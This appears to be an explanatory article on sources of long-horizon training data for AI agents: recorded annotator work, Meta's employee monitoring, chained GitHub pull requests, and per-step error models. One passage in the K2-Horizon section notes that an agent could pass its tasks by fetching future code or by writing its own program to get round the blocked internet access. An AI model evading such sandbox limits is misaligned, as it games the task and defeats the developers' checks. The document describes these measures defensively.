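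Experts demonstrated complex tasks, while novices attempted tasks they had never done. Someone who makes charts every week goes straight to the right menu, perhaps so automatically that they have little to say about it. A novice might open the wrong menus, search the web for instructions, try a button and undo the result. The expert's recording shows an efficient way to do the task. Recordings like the novice's, which show how a person finds a way, are rarer in training data because people who write tutorials already know one.

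ByteDance had first tried recording only the actions and adding the reasoning later. This pilot failed because it was nearly impossible to reconstruct what the annotator had been thinking, which is another reason to be wary of the "reasoning traces" that contractors write.

Thinking aloud takes time, and people who have to explain each step may choose steps that are easy to explain. They may also fall silent when the work gets hard, which is when their thoughts would be most useful to record. Skilled people also make many judgements without ever putting them into words. An experienced editor, for example, can feel that a paragraph is in the wrong place before knowing why.

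The clean-up removes more, including signs of confusion. An annotator might mutter, "No, that's not... oh, it's under Data." After rewriting, this could become "The option is not in this menu, so I will check the Data menu." The new version is easier to learn from, but it makes the decision look orderly. After the "enrichment" in step 6, some of the reasoning may not be the annotator's.

### Correcting the agent as it works

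ByteDance collected human data for supervised fine-tuning by having annotators work on tasks in a virtual computer. At each step, the latest version of UI-TARS-2 proposed several actions with its reasoning, and the annotator either accepted one or replaced it with better reasoning and a better action.

This was meant to fix a weakness of ordinary demonstrations, in which people don't make the same mistakes as the model. If the model tends to close a settings window without saving, a competent person's recording won't show how to recover from that. When the model chooses many of the actions, it makes its own mistakes, and the annotator shows it how to recover. The developers regularly updated the model and the tasks so that the corrections addressed its current weaknesses.

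The length of a trajectory collected this way doesn't reliably show how much work the annotator did. In a 60-step trajectory, the annotator might have accepted 55 of the agent's suggestions and written only five replacements.

### Nobody tested the recordings separately

The two kinds of human data went into training at different stages. The spoken recordings went into continual pre-training, an extra round of training on a broad mixture of material. Only a small share of that mixture was data about operating computers. The corrected runs were used alongside synthetic examples in supervised fine-tuning, where data about operating computers made up a much larger share.

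After reinforcement learning, the model generated new trajectories. The developers added the good ones to the fine-tuning data and the poorer ones to the continual pre-training data, then repeated the stages. Human recordings helped start this cycle, but more of the material came from the model with each round.

ByteDance's description of the collection omits the number of participants, the hours recorded and the typical length of a trajectory. The tasks covered common functions of popular programs, so most of them probably took minutes rather than days, even though the tool could run in the background all day.

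The scores don't show how much the recordings helped. The middle column of this table is for the last version before the final round of reinforcement learning.

| Test | UI-TARS-1.5 | UI-TARS-2 after supervised fine-tuning | Final UI-TARS-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld (desktop tasks) | 42.5 | 43.0 | 47.5 |
| AndroidWorld (phone tasks) | 64.2 | 64.6 | 73.3 |
| Online-Mind2Web (web tasks) | 75.8 | 83.7 | 88.2 |

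On desktop and phone tasks, the fine-tuned model was hardly better than its predecessor, UI-TARS-1.5, and nearly all the improvement came with reinforcement learning. The recordings may still have helped, because UI-TARS-1.5 had also trained on human annotations, and reinforcement learning might have achieved less without the earlier examples. The developers also saw substantial gains from reinforcement learning on general tasks unrelated to computer use, which may explain some of the improvement.

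A proper test would train one copy of the model with the full recordings, one with the recordings minus the spoken thoughts, and one with no recordings. The *UI-TARS-2 Technical Report* includes no such comparison.

During reinforcement learning on web tasks, the model's reasoning at each step became shorter as its rewards rose. ByteDance suggests that an agent doesn't need to deliberate once it can predict the right click. If so, spoken reasoning may help an agent learn an unfamiliar program but matter less once it knows the program. It might still help the agent decide what to do with the program, which these tasks mostly specified in advance.

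### Meta's recordings of its own staff

An employer has access to longer and more realistic work than a research team can easily arrange. In April 2026, Meta told its American employees that it would install software called the Model Capability Initiative on their work computers. iTnews' *Meta to start capturing employee mouse movements, keystrokes* reports that the software would log mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes on work-related sites and programs, and occasionally take screenshots.

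Meta's stated reason was that its models still had trouble with basic actions such as choosing from a dropdown menu or using keyboard shortcuts. In TechTarget's *Meta's AI training with keystrokes* (2026), Kayne McGladrey of the engineers' association IEEE adds that synthetic data lack the varied ways people respond to the unexpected, such as a window that moves, so human recordings could help a model recover from errors.

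None of this requires recording weeks of someone's work, since choosing from a menu takes two seconds. But Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, had described a larger aim in another memo, in which agents "primarily do the work" while employees direct and review them. He wanted agents to detect where a person felt the need to step in.

*Meta's AI training effort is capturing employee emails and browsing history* (Jacobs) describes internal documents showing that Meta's MCI programme covered more than 200 programs and websites. If an American employee had the tool running, it also captured emails and chats with colleagues abroad. Some employees concluded that it also logged code changes, browsing history and copied text. One argued that Meta would end up with an AI that could open the right menu, select the right item, paste the result in the right place and move on to the next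 step. A Meta spokesman called the employees' claims "fundamentally inaccurate", but did not respond to the technical details.

If the employees were right, MCI would have come closer than ScholaWrite or UI-TARS-2 to recording a long project as it happened, because it could follow someone from an email to a spreadsheet and back. But it had no equivalent of the spoken thoughts, so a model would have had to infer people's reasons from what they did and what they wrote to one another.

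### Objections and a leak

Employees could not opt out at first. They worried that the tool would capture passwords, immigration documents and credit card details (Mathur, 2026, *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired*). Some also feared that they were training their replacements, and Meta was planning to lay off a tenth of its workforce from 20 May. More than 1,800 eventually signed a petition against the programme.

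Meta said that it would use the data only to train models, with safeguards for sensitive content. In June it let employees pause the recording for up to half an hour at a time. They could also ask to be excluded permanently, though Hale (2026), in *'We have heard your concerns'*, thought Meta was unlikely to grant every request. The pauses can leave important gaps in a record of long work, because a person may switch off the recording during the conversation that changes a project's direction.

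The law differs sharply between countries. Ifeoma Ajunwa, a law professor at Yale, told Reuters that American federal law sets no limit on monitoring workers, and that state laws at most require employers to tell workers about it. Valerio De Stefano of York University in Toronto said that European law would probably prohibit a programme like Meta's. German courts have allowed keystroke logging only in exceptional cases, such as suspicion of a serious crime. Any large collection of such recordings may therefore come mostly from people in countries with weak protections.

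On 22 June, Meta paused MCI after discovering that staff across the company could access the recordings, as The Next Web's *Meta pauses its employee mouse-tracking program over data-security fears* (2026) reports. The exposed material included private conversations and information about employees' performance, according to Straight Arrow's *Private data leaked after Meta tracks employees’ keystrokes to train AI*. The petition had warned of such a breach in May. Meta said it had no sign that anyone had looked at the data improperly. The programme was still suspended in September, and Meta said participation would be voluntary if it resumed.

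It is unclear whether Meta's models learned anything from the recordings. NDTV's *Meta Was Collecting Employee Data To Train Its AI* reports that in July a manager said Meta had not used the data to train its latest models, while Bosworth told employees that the data had been more useful than expected. Both statements could be true if Meta used the data for tests or small experiments, but the company has published no results.

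### Idle hours and short tasks

Even with willing participants, a developer would have trouble turning months of recordings into training examples. An employee's day includes lunch, waiting for programs to load and unrelated messages. A filter could delete every stretch without typing, but a twenty-minute pause might be a coffee break or the time when someone worked out why a plan would fail. If a person works on three projects in a morning, somebody also has to decide which click in the recording belonged to which project.

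Companies may already have detailed recordings of paid data workers. The Straits Times' *Privacy group files complaints against Scale AI over alleged worker surveillance* reports that the privacy group noyb filed complaints in four European countries in October 2026. They concern Outlier, a platform run by Scale AI, a data company 49% owned by Meta. The group alleges that Outlier records workers' keystrokes and mouse movements every few seconds. Researchers at DiPLab, a Paris collective, found that the resulting file could be turned into a video of an entire work session.

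The complaints describe these files as surveillance, and it isn't known whether anyone has trained a model on them. They would be of limited use for teaching a model to do long work, because the tasks are short. One of the DiPLab researchers said that Outlier had offered bonuses of $100 to $200 for completing 200 tasks in 24 hours, which allows about seven minutes per task even if the worker doesn't sleep.

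## daVinci-Agency and long examples drawn from software history

Programmers record much of their long work without anyone watching their screens. Most teams use version control, which saves each accepted state of the code, and many projects publish the whole history on the website GitHub. To change the code, a programmer opens a pull request, which contains the proposed change and a description of its purpose. Other people comment, the programmer revises, and the project's maintainers accept or reject the result. Weeks later, someone may open another pull request to fix a bug in the first.

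*daVinci-Agency* (2026) turns chains of related pull requests into long training examples. Its researchers consider hand-made examples of long work too expensive to collect in large numbers. The original human pull requests supply the goals and a standard for checking, and a model does the work recorded in each example. The researchers report that 239 such examples beat a set of 66,000 by more than 148%. Taken at face value, this result would mean that a developer needs very few long examples.

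### From linked changes to one long run

The researchers picked nine projects, including the numerical library NumPy, with about 62,000 pull requests between them. They built each example in four steps:

1. They looked for pull requests that cite an earlier one in a commit message or review comment, and linked up to five of them into a chain.
2. A language model rewrote each pull request as a goal. The goal explains the problem and names the relevant files, but leaves out function names and the details of the solution. The first goal comes with an overview of the whole chain.
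3. An agent running GLM-4.6, a model from Zhipu, worked through the goals in order. At each new stage, its earlier changes carried over, so it had to live with its own decisions.
4. GLM-4.6 also acted as judge. It compared each patch with the one the project had accepted and gave a score from 0 to 1. If the score was below 0.8, the agent received written comments and could revise up to three times. The researchers discarded runs that still fell short.

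The resulting trajectories average 85,000 tokens and 116 tool calls, such as reading a file or running a command. GLM-4.6 was also the main model trained on them, so it learned from its own filtered work. A model filters the work by judging the code, and a patch can pass this filter without passing the project's tests.

### A feature, a fault and a repair

Suppose a Python library for reading data files has three linked pull requests. Number 310 adds an option to skip blank rows. Its code treats a row as blank if every value in it counts as "false", which in Python includes zeros as well as empty cells. Number 342 cites number 310 and fixes this bug, which had dropped every dry day from a user's rainfall file, by counting only empty cells as blank. Number 401 adds the same option to a second function, which exports files.

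The first goal might be to let users leave out empty lines in files from older instruments. The agent finds the file reader and adds the option. The second goal is to fix a problem where some users lose valid measurements when they switch the option on. The agent makes a small file with a row of zeros, sees that the row disappears, and corrects the rule for which lines count as empty. The third goal is to use the corrected rule in the export function. If the agent copies the old rule, the judge should give a low score, and the agent gets a comment and another try.

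An example made from number 310 alone would end with code that looks finished. In the chain, that code later fails, and a decision from the second stage limits what the agent can do in the third.

The chain still leaves out how anyone found the fault. Somebody looked for a dry week in March and noticed that it was missing, whereas the agent is told that there is a problem. The agent might also have written the first stage correctly, so that its own code needs no repair. The researchers handle this by applying the agent's earlier patch to the project's code as it stood before the next pull request. That code would normally include the human programmer's faulty version, but the paper does not explain what happens when the agent's patch conflicts with it.

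### 239 examples against 66,000

The 148% figure is for Toolathlon, a benchmark of long tasks that require many different tools. The researchers fine-tuned GLM-4.6 on each dataset below. All scores are percentages, and the last column averages six results from five benchmarks.

| Training set | Examples | SWE-bench Verified | Toolathlon | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (GLM-4.6 as released) | 0 | 60.8 | 15.7 | 44.1 |
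| SWE-Smith | 66,000 | 40.4 | 9.3 | 37.3 |
| CodeAgent | 59,939 | 18.4 | 5.6 | 28.1 |
| CC-Bench | 260 | 61.8 | 0 | 43.6 |
| Single pull requests | 2,786 | 16.6 | 12.0 | 31.5 |
| Pull requests chained by date | 600 | 61.6 | 21.3 | 42.5 |
| Pull requests chained by citation | 239 | 63.2 | 23.1 | 47.5 |

The model trained on 239 examples scored 23.1% on Toolathlon, and the model trained on 66,000 examples from SWE-Smith scored 9.3%, which gives the 148% figure. But GLM-4.6 scored 15.7% with no extra training, so nearly half of the 13.8-point gap comes from SWE-Smith making the model worse. The scores are consistent with a benchmark of 108 tasks, of which the three models would have solved 25, 10 and 17 respectively. A gain of eight tasks over GLM-4.6 could be partly luck. Across all six results, the average gain over GLM-4.6 is 3.4 points.

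The researchers used the same starting model and training settings for every set but did not match the sets for length, total text, subject or source. Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced SWE-Smith's trajectories in a different harness, so GLM-4.6 had to imitate another model's habits, whereas the 239 examples were in GLM-4.6's own style.

Using the same settings also means that the larger sets changed the model far more. The published settings are two passes through the data with 64 examples per update, so 239 examples produce about 7 updates and 66,000 produce about 2,060. GLM-4.6 was already a heavily trained agent, so a few updates could improve it, while thousands could overwrite some of what it knew. The table fits this explanation fairly well. The three sets with 600 examples or fewer changed the average score by no more than about 3.5 points, while the three larger sets all lowered it by more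 than 6.

### What the variants show

The set of single pull requests was meant to show that the chains matter. Training on it cut the SWE-bench score from 60.8% to 16.6%, which the researchers attribute to the lack of links between stages. Poor-quality examples seem a more likely cause than short length alone, because SWE-bench tasks are also single repairs. In a separate experiment with 1,181 examples, GLM-4.6 scored 61.8% on SWE-bench after training on runs filtered for quality and 9.0% after training on unfiltered runs.

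*Marathoner* (Zhang, Ou and colleagues, 2026) reports good results with single pull requests. The researchers built tasks from 100,000 of them and kept only runs that passed every test. Training on these runs, followed by reinforcement learning, raised the small model Qwen3.5-9B from 27.3% to 51.3% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, before the researchers added any chains. The two results don't contradict each other, because *Marathoner* started with a weaker model and used a much stronger teacher, Kimi K3. But they make it hard to blame the collapse of GLM-4.6 on the lack of chains.

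The comparison with chains ordered by date is more informative, since both sets have several stages. The researchers conclude that real dependencies between changes matter more than length, because the chains linked by citation averaged 5 points higher. The whole difference comes from one benchmark, in which the agent serves simulated customers of a shop and an airline. On the other four, the chains ordered by date averaged 38.9% and the linked ones 38.6%. It isn't obvious why dependencies between software changes would help with serving customers but not with programming.

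### LIMI and its 78 examples

*LIMI* (Xiao, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper from an overlapping group, makes a similar claim with even fewer examples. The team collected 60 requests from working programmers and researchers and wrote 18 more from pull requests. Four doctoral students then worked on all 78 with GPT-5, retrying each until it succeeded. The trajectories average 42,400 tokens, and the longest has 152,000. GPT-5 carried out the steps, but the trajectories include the students' feedback and clarifications, so they are closer to recorded human work than the daVinci-Agency chains are.

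Training on these examples raised GLM-4.5's score on AgencyBench from 45.1% to 73.5%. Training the same model on 10,000 examples from CodeAgent instead raised its score to only 47.8%, and training it on the 260 examples from CC-Bench lowered its score to 29.2%.

AgencyBench has ten tasks, and several of LIMI's researchers helped to create it. For the test, the models also used SII CLI, the command-line program in which the students and GPT-5 had recorded the training examples, so only LIMI's model had been trained with the tools used in the test. The training examples may also overlap with the test in content. The paper's sample request is for a Gomoku board game, starting with drawing the board and ending with an advanced computer opponent. One of the ten test tasks is to build a Gomoku game, "from basic UI and rules to an advanced AI with replay".

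The gains were much smaller on seven results from other benchmarks. With SII CLI, the average rose from about 42% to 46%, and without it from 48.7% to 50.0%. A few dozen long examples evidently taught GLM-4.5 to do much better at one kind of task in one program. Similarly, in the LongWriter research, 666 examples were enough to get longer answers from a model. In both cases, the model probably had most of the ability already.

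### Eleven thousand invented tasks

If a few hundred examples can compete with tens of thousands, their length may not be the reason. In *LiteCoder-Terminal*, Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) got comparable results from a medium-sized set of fairly short runs, without using software history.

A model first invents a task in one of ten areas, such as networking, security or games. Other model-run agents then write precise instructions, set up the files and software, produce a solution, and write tests. The agent that writes the tests has to imagine a lazy student who hands in an empty file, and then an expert who solves the task in an unexpected way. The tests should fail the student and pass the expert. The pipeline rejects tasks that an agent could not reasonably finish in about an hour.

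Two MiniMax models attempted the tasks, and a judge model removed runs in which the agent repeated itself, ignored error messages or gave up at the first obstacle. This left 11,255 trajectories with an average of 27.4 turns. Peng and colleagues compared their 32-billion-parameter model with others of the same size on three versions of Terminal-Bench.

| Model | Training trajectories | Average success rate |
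|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, the starting point for LiteCoder | none of these | 10.1% |
| LiteCoder-Terminal | 11,255 | 27.2% |
| TerminalTraj | 50,700 | 29.3% |
| Nemotron-Terminal | 490,500 | 28.7% |

The largest set has nearly 44 times as many examples as LiteCoder's, but the model trained on it scored only 1.5 points higher. The teachers and filters differed, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of quantity either. But it suggests that adding examples beyond the first ten thousand or so helps little, even when none of them is especially long. A developer who saw only the daVinci-Agency result might attribute to length a gain that careful selection can also produce.

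Peng and colleagues also built 602 environments where an agent can practise and be scored. Training their smallest model on pairs of better and worse attempts from these environments raised its average from 13.7% to 14.5%.

### Changing the length and little else

*daVinci-Agency* includes one experiment on length. The researchers took successful runs averaging 59,000 tokens and extended them to an average of 85,000 by having the agent complete more of the pull requests in each chain. They kept the same teacher, projects and filter. Training on the longer runs improved results on SWE-bench and the customer-service benchmark by up to 8% in relative terms, but the longer set also contained more text and more solved tasks. To separate length from quantity, the researchers could have cut the longer runs at the boundaries between pull requests and trained another copy of the model on the pieces.

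*Scaling Verifiable Environments for Long-horizon Work Agents* (2026) kept the number of examples fixed. The researchers randomly drew 1,000 trajectories from each of three groups, all recorded in the same harness, and fine-tuned a separate copy of the same base model on each sample. They then measured how the three copies used tools on the WildClaw benchmark.

| Turns in each training example | Tool calls | Productive calls |
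|---|---|---|
| 0–20 | 17.7 | 11.7 |
| 21–40 | 38.3 | 23.1 |
| 41–60 | 42.0 | 24.0 |

This is good evidence that the length of the examples affects how long an agent keeps working, but weaker evidence that longer examples are better. Going from the middle group to the longest added 3.7 calls, and only about one of those was productive. The groups also differ in more than length, since a run of 50 turns contains more text than a run of 10 and probably comes from a harder task.

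For the same task, shorter examples tend to be better training data. *SWE-TRACE* (2026) compared training on successful runs as recorded with training on shortened versions of such runs. The shortened versions raised the share of software problems solved from 33.6% to 37.8% for a small model and from 56.4% to 59.2% for a larger one. An earlier comparison of the shortest and longest successful attempts at the same terminal tasks also favored the shortest. Extra steps therefore seem useful for training only when the task needs them.

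After training on the long examples in *daVinci-Agency*, GLM-4.6 used about 114,000 fewer tokens per SWE-bench task, which suggests that it did not simply learn to work for longer. This may be because each example is made up of fairly brief pieces of work. An example with 116 tool calls spread over, say, four pull requests has only 29 calls per request.

Zhang and colleagues, who built Marathoner, made chained tasks by joining five random, unrelated tasks, each with its own code. Training on these added 2.2 points on a set of 17 very hard problems and 3.5 on Terminal-Bench 2.0. No stage depended on another, so real software history can't explain the gain. But the chained tasks were also additional training data, and in the same project, results kept improving as the number of reinforcement learning tasks rose from 1,000 to 8,000.

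None of these experiments fully isolates the effect of length. Together they suggest that longer chains of real tasks help somewhat, padding hurts, and the quality of the runs matters at least as much as either. They don't support the stronger claim that a few long examples can replace many.

### Two million pull requests

Developers with more resources use more chains. *K2-Horizon* (2026), which describes a family of open models from a university institute in Abu Dhabi, reports building 10,175 chains from two million pull requests. Each chain follows one project's pull requests in the order they were opened, whether or not they cite one another. The trajectories contain about 7 billion tokens, roughly 350 times as many as the 239 daVinci-Agency examples.

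To keep costs down, the agent starts a fresh session for each pull request, with the code as it left it and a short handoff note listing finished work, unverified work and possible problems. Once a run has used about 512,000 tokens, the program stops it, removes the notes and joins the sessions into one conversation. The new model is therefore trained on a conversation that reads as if the agent remembered everything, when it actually knew only what was in the code and the note, much like a participant in Ought's ten-minute relay. If the agent forgot by the twentieth pull request why it had rejected an idea in the third, the example may teach the new model to ignore useful context.

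Another difficulty with using real history is that the answers are public. The easiest way for an agent to complete a pull request is to download the version of the project that already includes it. The *K2-Horizon* team deleted the later history from the agent's copy and blocked web searches, page downloads and the usual commands for fetching code. An agent could still have written its own program to reach the internet, though the team saw no sign of this in the runs it inspected.

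The chains were one of many things that went into the finished models, so the models' scores don't show how much the chains helped. Pull requests are also useful before agent training begins. *daVinci-Dev* (2026) used 68.6 billion tokens of them and found that keeping the relevant files together with the edits worked better than splitting each pull request into separate exercises.

### Work that leaves no versions behind

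*The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) explains why GitHub is a convenient source. A well-made pull request contains a description, a code change, and tests that can show whether the change works. The raw material is noisy, but a program can filter much of it. A developer can also restore a project to its exact state on any past day and let an agent continue from there, as often as necessary.

Few other kinds of work have all of this. The analyst's employer may still have the drafts of her packaging company valuation, but it has good reason to keep them private. A model could redo her spreadsheet, but nobody can rerun the negotiation that followed to see how the client would have reacted to a different price.

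Some records are public, such as Wikipedia's edit history and the amendments to bills that many parliaments publish. These show what changed and sometimes why. But they lack a test, so a developer would need a model or a person to judge each stage, as daVinci-Agency did for code. Social work, teaching and management leave even fewer records, because much of the work is conversation that nobody writes down.

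Long training tasks in software may not require a project's development history. *From Repositories to Training Environments* (2026) turns real projects into tasks in which an agent builds the whole program from a written specification. Training on these tasks raised a model's score on NL2Repo-Bench by 22.6 percentage points. The same approach could work wherever finished products are public and easy to test, though these conditions again favour software.

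In other domains, developers can create long examples artificially. For web research, the *K2-Horizon* team set a target of 32,000, 128,000 or 512,000 tokens for each conversation and had a simulated user keep asking questions. The program removed any type of message that might lead the agent to finish before the conversation reached 60% of its target. Half of the longest conversations reached at least 82% of their target. The simulated user could challenge a finding or change direction, but no problems in a real project had forced anyone to revise earlier work.

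## Long execution by models trained on short tasks

Long tasks may not require anything that short examples can't teach. A long task is a series of short steps, and a model that makes fewer mistakes at each step will get further before it fails. If nothing more is involved, a developer can keep buying short tasks and its models will learn to complete longer ones, so chained pull requests and recorded weeks of office work wouldn't be worth their cost.

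### One mistake in a hundred steps

Suppose a model gets each step right with probability p, the steps are independent, and a single mistake ruins the task. The model then completes t steps with probability p^t. To find the number of steps it completes half the time, set p^t = 0.5 and take logarithms of both sides, which gives t × ln(p) = ln(0.5), or

t = ln(0.5) / ln(p).

| Success at each step | Steps completed half the time | Steps completed 80% of the time |
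|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 2 |
| 99% | 69 | 22 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 |

When mistakes are rare, halving a model's error rate roughly doubles the length of task it can complete. Raising accuracy on each step from 99% to 99.9% would add less than one point to the score on a test of single steps, but it makes tasks ten times as long feasible. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) use this result in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* to argue that short tests can make progress look slower than it is.

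Under this formula, anything that raises p improves long execution, including training on millions of five-minute tasks. But the formula assumes that the model never corrects a mistake, so its estimate is too low for a programmer who runs tests. It also assumes that the five-hundredth step is as easy as the first, which may make the estimate too high. Sinha and colleagues checked the second assumption.

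### Adding numbers from a list

The task is meant to rule out failures caused by bad planning or missing knowledge. The prompt contains a dictionary that gives each of a set of five-letter words a whole number between −99 and 99, so the model needs no other knowledge. In each turn the model is told which word to look up, so it has nothing to plan. It finds the word's number and adds it to a running total. If "apple" is 37 and "chair" is −12, the total after those two turns is 25.

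The researchers tested models of 4 to 32 billion parameters from the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, having them answer without writing out any reasoning. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, was more likely than not to have made an error by turn 15. A model with a constant 99% success rate per turn would not have reached that point until turn 69, while a 50% chance of an error by turn 15 corresponds to an average success rate of about 95.5%. Larger models went many more turns without an error than smaller ones, although the task required no extra knowledge and there was almost no room to improve on first-turn accuracy.

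Accuracy also fell as the turns went by. The researchers counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even when that total was wrong, so inherited mistakes don't explain the drop. The conversation might have become too long, or the model might have been imitating its own errors. To separate these explanations, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the model's earlier answers so that a chosen share of them were wrong, then measured its accuracy at turn 100.

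When all the earlier answers were correct, models with more than 200 billion parameters were still nearly perfect at turn 100, so length alone barely reduced their accuracy. Their accuracy dropped as the share of wrong earlier answers rose, and increasing model size did not prevent this. The researchers call this effect self-conditioning. They suspect that it comes from training models to produce the most likely continuation of a text, since a record full of mistakes is likely to continue with more mistakes.

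Versions of Qwen3 that reason before answering did not have this problem. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Reinforcement learning may have trained them to get the task right rather than just continue the text. Or it may simply be because the software removes the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model works out each new turn afresh. Deleting old turns helped the non-reasoning models too, but telling them to check their answers did not fully fix the problem.

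Reasoning also let models do far more in one turn. The researchers measured the largest number of words a model could add up in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. Without written reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 could add up no more than six. R1, built from the same base model, reached over 100, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 432, and GPT-5 reached 2,176. By the formula, completing 2,176 steps with 80% accuracy requires an error rate of about one in 10,000 per step. A person who spent ten seconds on each word would need about six hours to add up that many.

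The gap between DeepSeek-V3 and R1 is the result most relevant to training on short examples. R1's reinforcement learning used mostly self-contained questions with checkable answers, and none of them, as far as DeepSeek's account shows, involved adding up long lists. After this training, the model could execute more steps. Adding numbers is unusually easy for a long task, though, because the order doesn't matter and a model can total the list in batches. Sinha and colleagues consider success at their task necessary but not sufficient for long real work. An agent doing real work has many possible actions at each step, and often more than one sensible plan.

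### School problems in a chain

Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues (2025), in *h1*, asked whether a developer could train a model for longer reasoning using only short problems. They took questions from GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems, and made each answer an input to the next question.

In one chain, Weng babysits for 50 minutes at $12 an hour and earns $10. Betty wants a wallet that costs ten times that amount. She has half the money, her parents give her $15 and her grandparents give her twice as much as her parents, so she still needs $5. James writes a letter of that many pages to each of two friends twice a week, which makes 1,040 pages a year. The program that builds the chain already has the final answer, so nobody has to write or label anything new.

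The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small chat model, with reinforcement learning that rewarded only the final answer. They started with single problems, then lengthened the chains one problem at a time, up to five, with 200 training steps at each length. They compared this with the same amount of training on only single problems, only chains of five, or a mix of all lengths. The table gives the percentage of chains that each version solved.

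| Training | 1 problem | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.8 | 35.1 | 20.1 | 6.7 | 3.6 | 0 |
| Single problems only | 86.8 | 37.1 | 21.4 | 6.7 | 3.9 | 0.3 |
| Chains of five only | 82.7 | 43.4 | 20.4 | 3.2 | 1.5 | 0.3 |
| All lengths mixed | 82.8 | 12.7 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Gradually longer chains | 86.0 | 58.5 | 36.4 | 18.8 | 9.8 | 3.5 |

If errors were independent, a model that solves 82.8% of single problems would solve 68.5% of pairs. It solved 35.1%. Motwani and colleagues therefore add a second factor to the formula. If s(j) is the chance that everything is correct after j problems, then

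s(j) = p × σ(j) × s(j−1),

where p is the success rate on a single problem and σ(j) is the reliability of carrying the work forward to problem j, for example by remembering which earlier answer to use. The value of σ for the first problem is 1, so for pairs σ(2) = s(2)/p². From the table, that was 0.51 before training, 0.49 after training on single problems, and 0.79 after training on gradually longer chains. Practice on single problems made the model slightly better at single problems and did nothing for the second factor.

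This is the best evidence here against relying on p alone, but σ may include more than keeping track. Substituting one answer into another problem can produce awkward numbers, so a chained problem about a 47-page letter may involve harder arithmetic than the original question. The result might also differ in a stronger model, although two other small models showed gains too.

Training only on chains of five problems failed because success was too rare. A model that solves each problem 80% of the time would finish a chain of twenty about once in 87 attempts and get no reward for the rest. If training on shorter chains first raised its accuracy to 99% per problem, it would finish the chain of twenty 82% of the time. In a simplified mathematical model, Motwani and colleagues show that the number of attempts needed for a useful update grows exponentially with chain length if training starts at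 full length, but only in proportion to length if the chains are lengthened gradually.

Training on chained problems also improved accuracy on some problems that were not chained. On the 2024 AIME, the school mathematics competition that DeepSeek used for R1-Zero, accuracy rose from 5.1% to 10.5%, or from about 1.5 to 3.2 of the 30 problems. Ordinary training on single problems raised it to 6.9%. On a set of logic problems, the score rose from 22.9% to 47.1%, while ordinary training lowered it to 12.4%. Geometry scores fell slightly. The trained model also solved more chains of six, seven and eight problems than the original when each model had 128 attempts. Motwani and colleagues take this as evidence of new ability, against the view of Yue and colleagues that reinforcement learning only makes existing reasoning more frequent.

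Nobody wrote long demonstrations for this training, but the model did need longer tasks to practise on. A developer can apparently use fewer of these too, since training sets with somewhat more short chains and fewer long ones did as well as an even split, though they required more computing. Still, even the longest training chain would take a person only several minutes. The prompt states exactly where each answer goes, and the model never has to rethink its approach to an earlier problem because of what it finds in a later one.

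### Five reasons for failing at long tasks

In April 2026, a researcher who had helped METR develop its measure of task length listed five possible reasons why current models do worse on longer tasks:

1. Long tasks are vaguer and call for more judgement. A one-minute programming job might be a simple database query, while a month-long one involves talking to the person who wants the software and writing code that others can maintain.
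2. They require specialised know-how that is hard to look up.
3. They take more steps, so there are more chances for a random failure.
4. They take the model into unfamiliar territory, including very long records of its own output and its own mistakes.
5. They require managing time and other resources, such as knowing when to drop an approach that isn't working.

The researcher thought the historical cause was probably training on many short tasks and few long ones, because short tasks are easier to make and the same computing budget covers more of them. The list of reasons is meant to identify what the finished model lacks, but the fourth reason is very close to the historical cause, since long records are unfamiliar only because training contained so few. The researcher doubted that the second reason explained much in METR's tests, where models seem to know the relevant fields well.

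The third reason restates the per-step formula in words. The researcher objected to it because the fitted failure rate of AI agents falls as a task proceeds. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports figures for the company's own research work that fit this pattern. In October, agents succeeded at 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight. If every hour carried the same risk of failure, doubling the length should have squared the success rate, giving about 21%.

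The failure rate per step can fall even if the agent doesn't get better as it goes along, because runs on riskier tasks tend to end sooner. Suppose half of all tasks carry a 1% risk of failure at each step and the other half a 10% risk. The average risk at the first step is 5.5%. After 20 steps, most runs on the riskier tasks have failed, and the average risk among the remaining runs is 2.2%, although no task has become safer. This may also reconcile the objection with Sinha and colleagues, who saw accuracy fall over time. They gave every model the same simple task, so there were no harder tasks to drop out early.

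Another problem with the simple formula is that no single p describes a model, since models have different time horizons in different fields. Human working time also may not be proportional to the number of steps an agent takes.

A reader of the list proposed a sixth reason, that models can't manage their context well. On this view, most reinforcement learning uses tasks that fit into the context window, so models don't have to learn the note-taking that people rely on. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long tasks, distinguishes three properties that researchers often confuse. The horizon is the number of actions the task requires, context length is the size of the model's context window, and long-term memory is the whole system's ability to keep information from one step or session available later. A model with a short context window can complete a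 long task if its harness keeps good summaries. Without long-term memory, a model starts each session with no information from the last, however large its context window is.

Chen and colleagues' survey uses the term "horizon gap" for the difference between what a model can do in one step and what a system can reliably finish over many. Its main finding across the literature is that a single pass-or-fail result becomes less informative as tasks lengthen, so researchers are adding scores for individual steps in both training and testing. The survey also concludes that the harness, rather than the model, often limits the length of task an agent can finish. It leaves open how much of an agent's ability comes from the model and how much from the harness, and whether any general theory can predict reliability on long tasks.

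### Whether people need practice

The historical explanation implies that models would do better with more practice at long work. In an online exchange about why models lag behind people on long projects, one participant attributed the gap to the training data. In this account, a model predicts the next token about ten trillion times, then solves perhaps ten million puzzles and other short tasks. A user then asks it for several days of work, and it has never had to learn and adapt over that long a period.

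Another participant partly agreed but thought the argument was too strong. In their view, people who had only done school projects of about eight hours would probably succeed at year-long projects, provided the school projects had been hard and varied. They would struggle at first, then work out what to do from what happened as they went.

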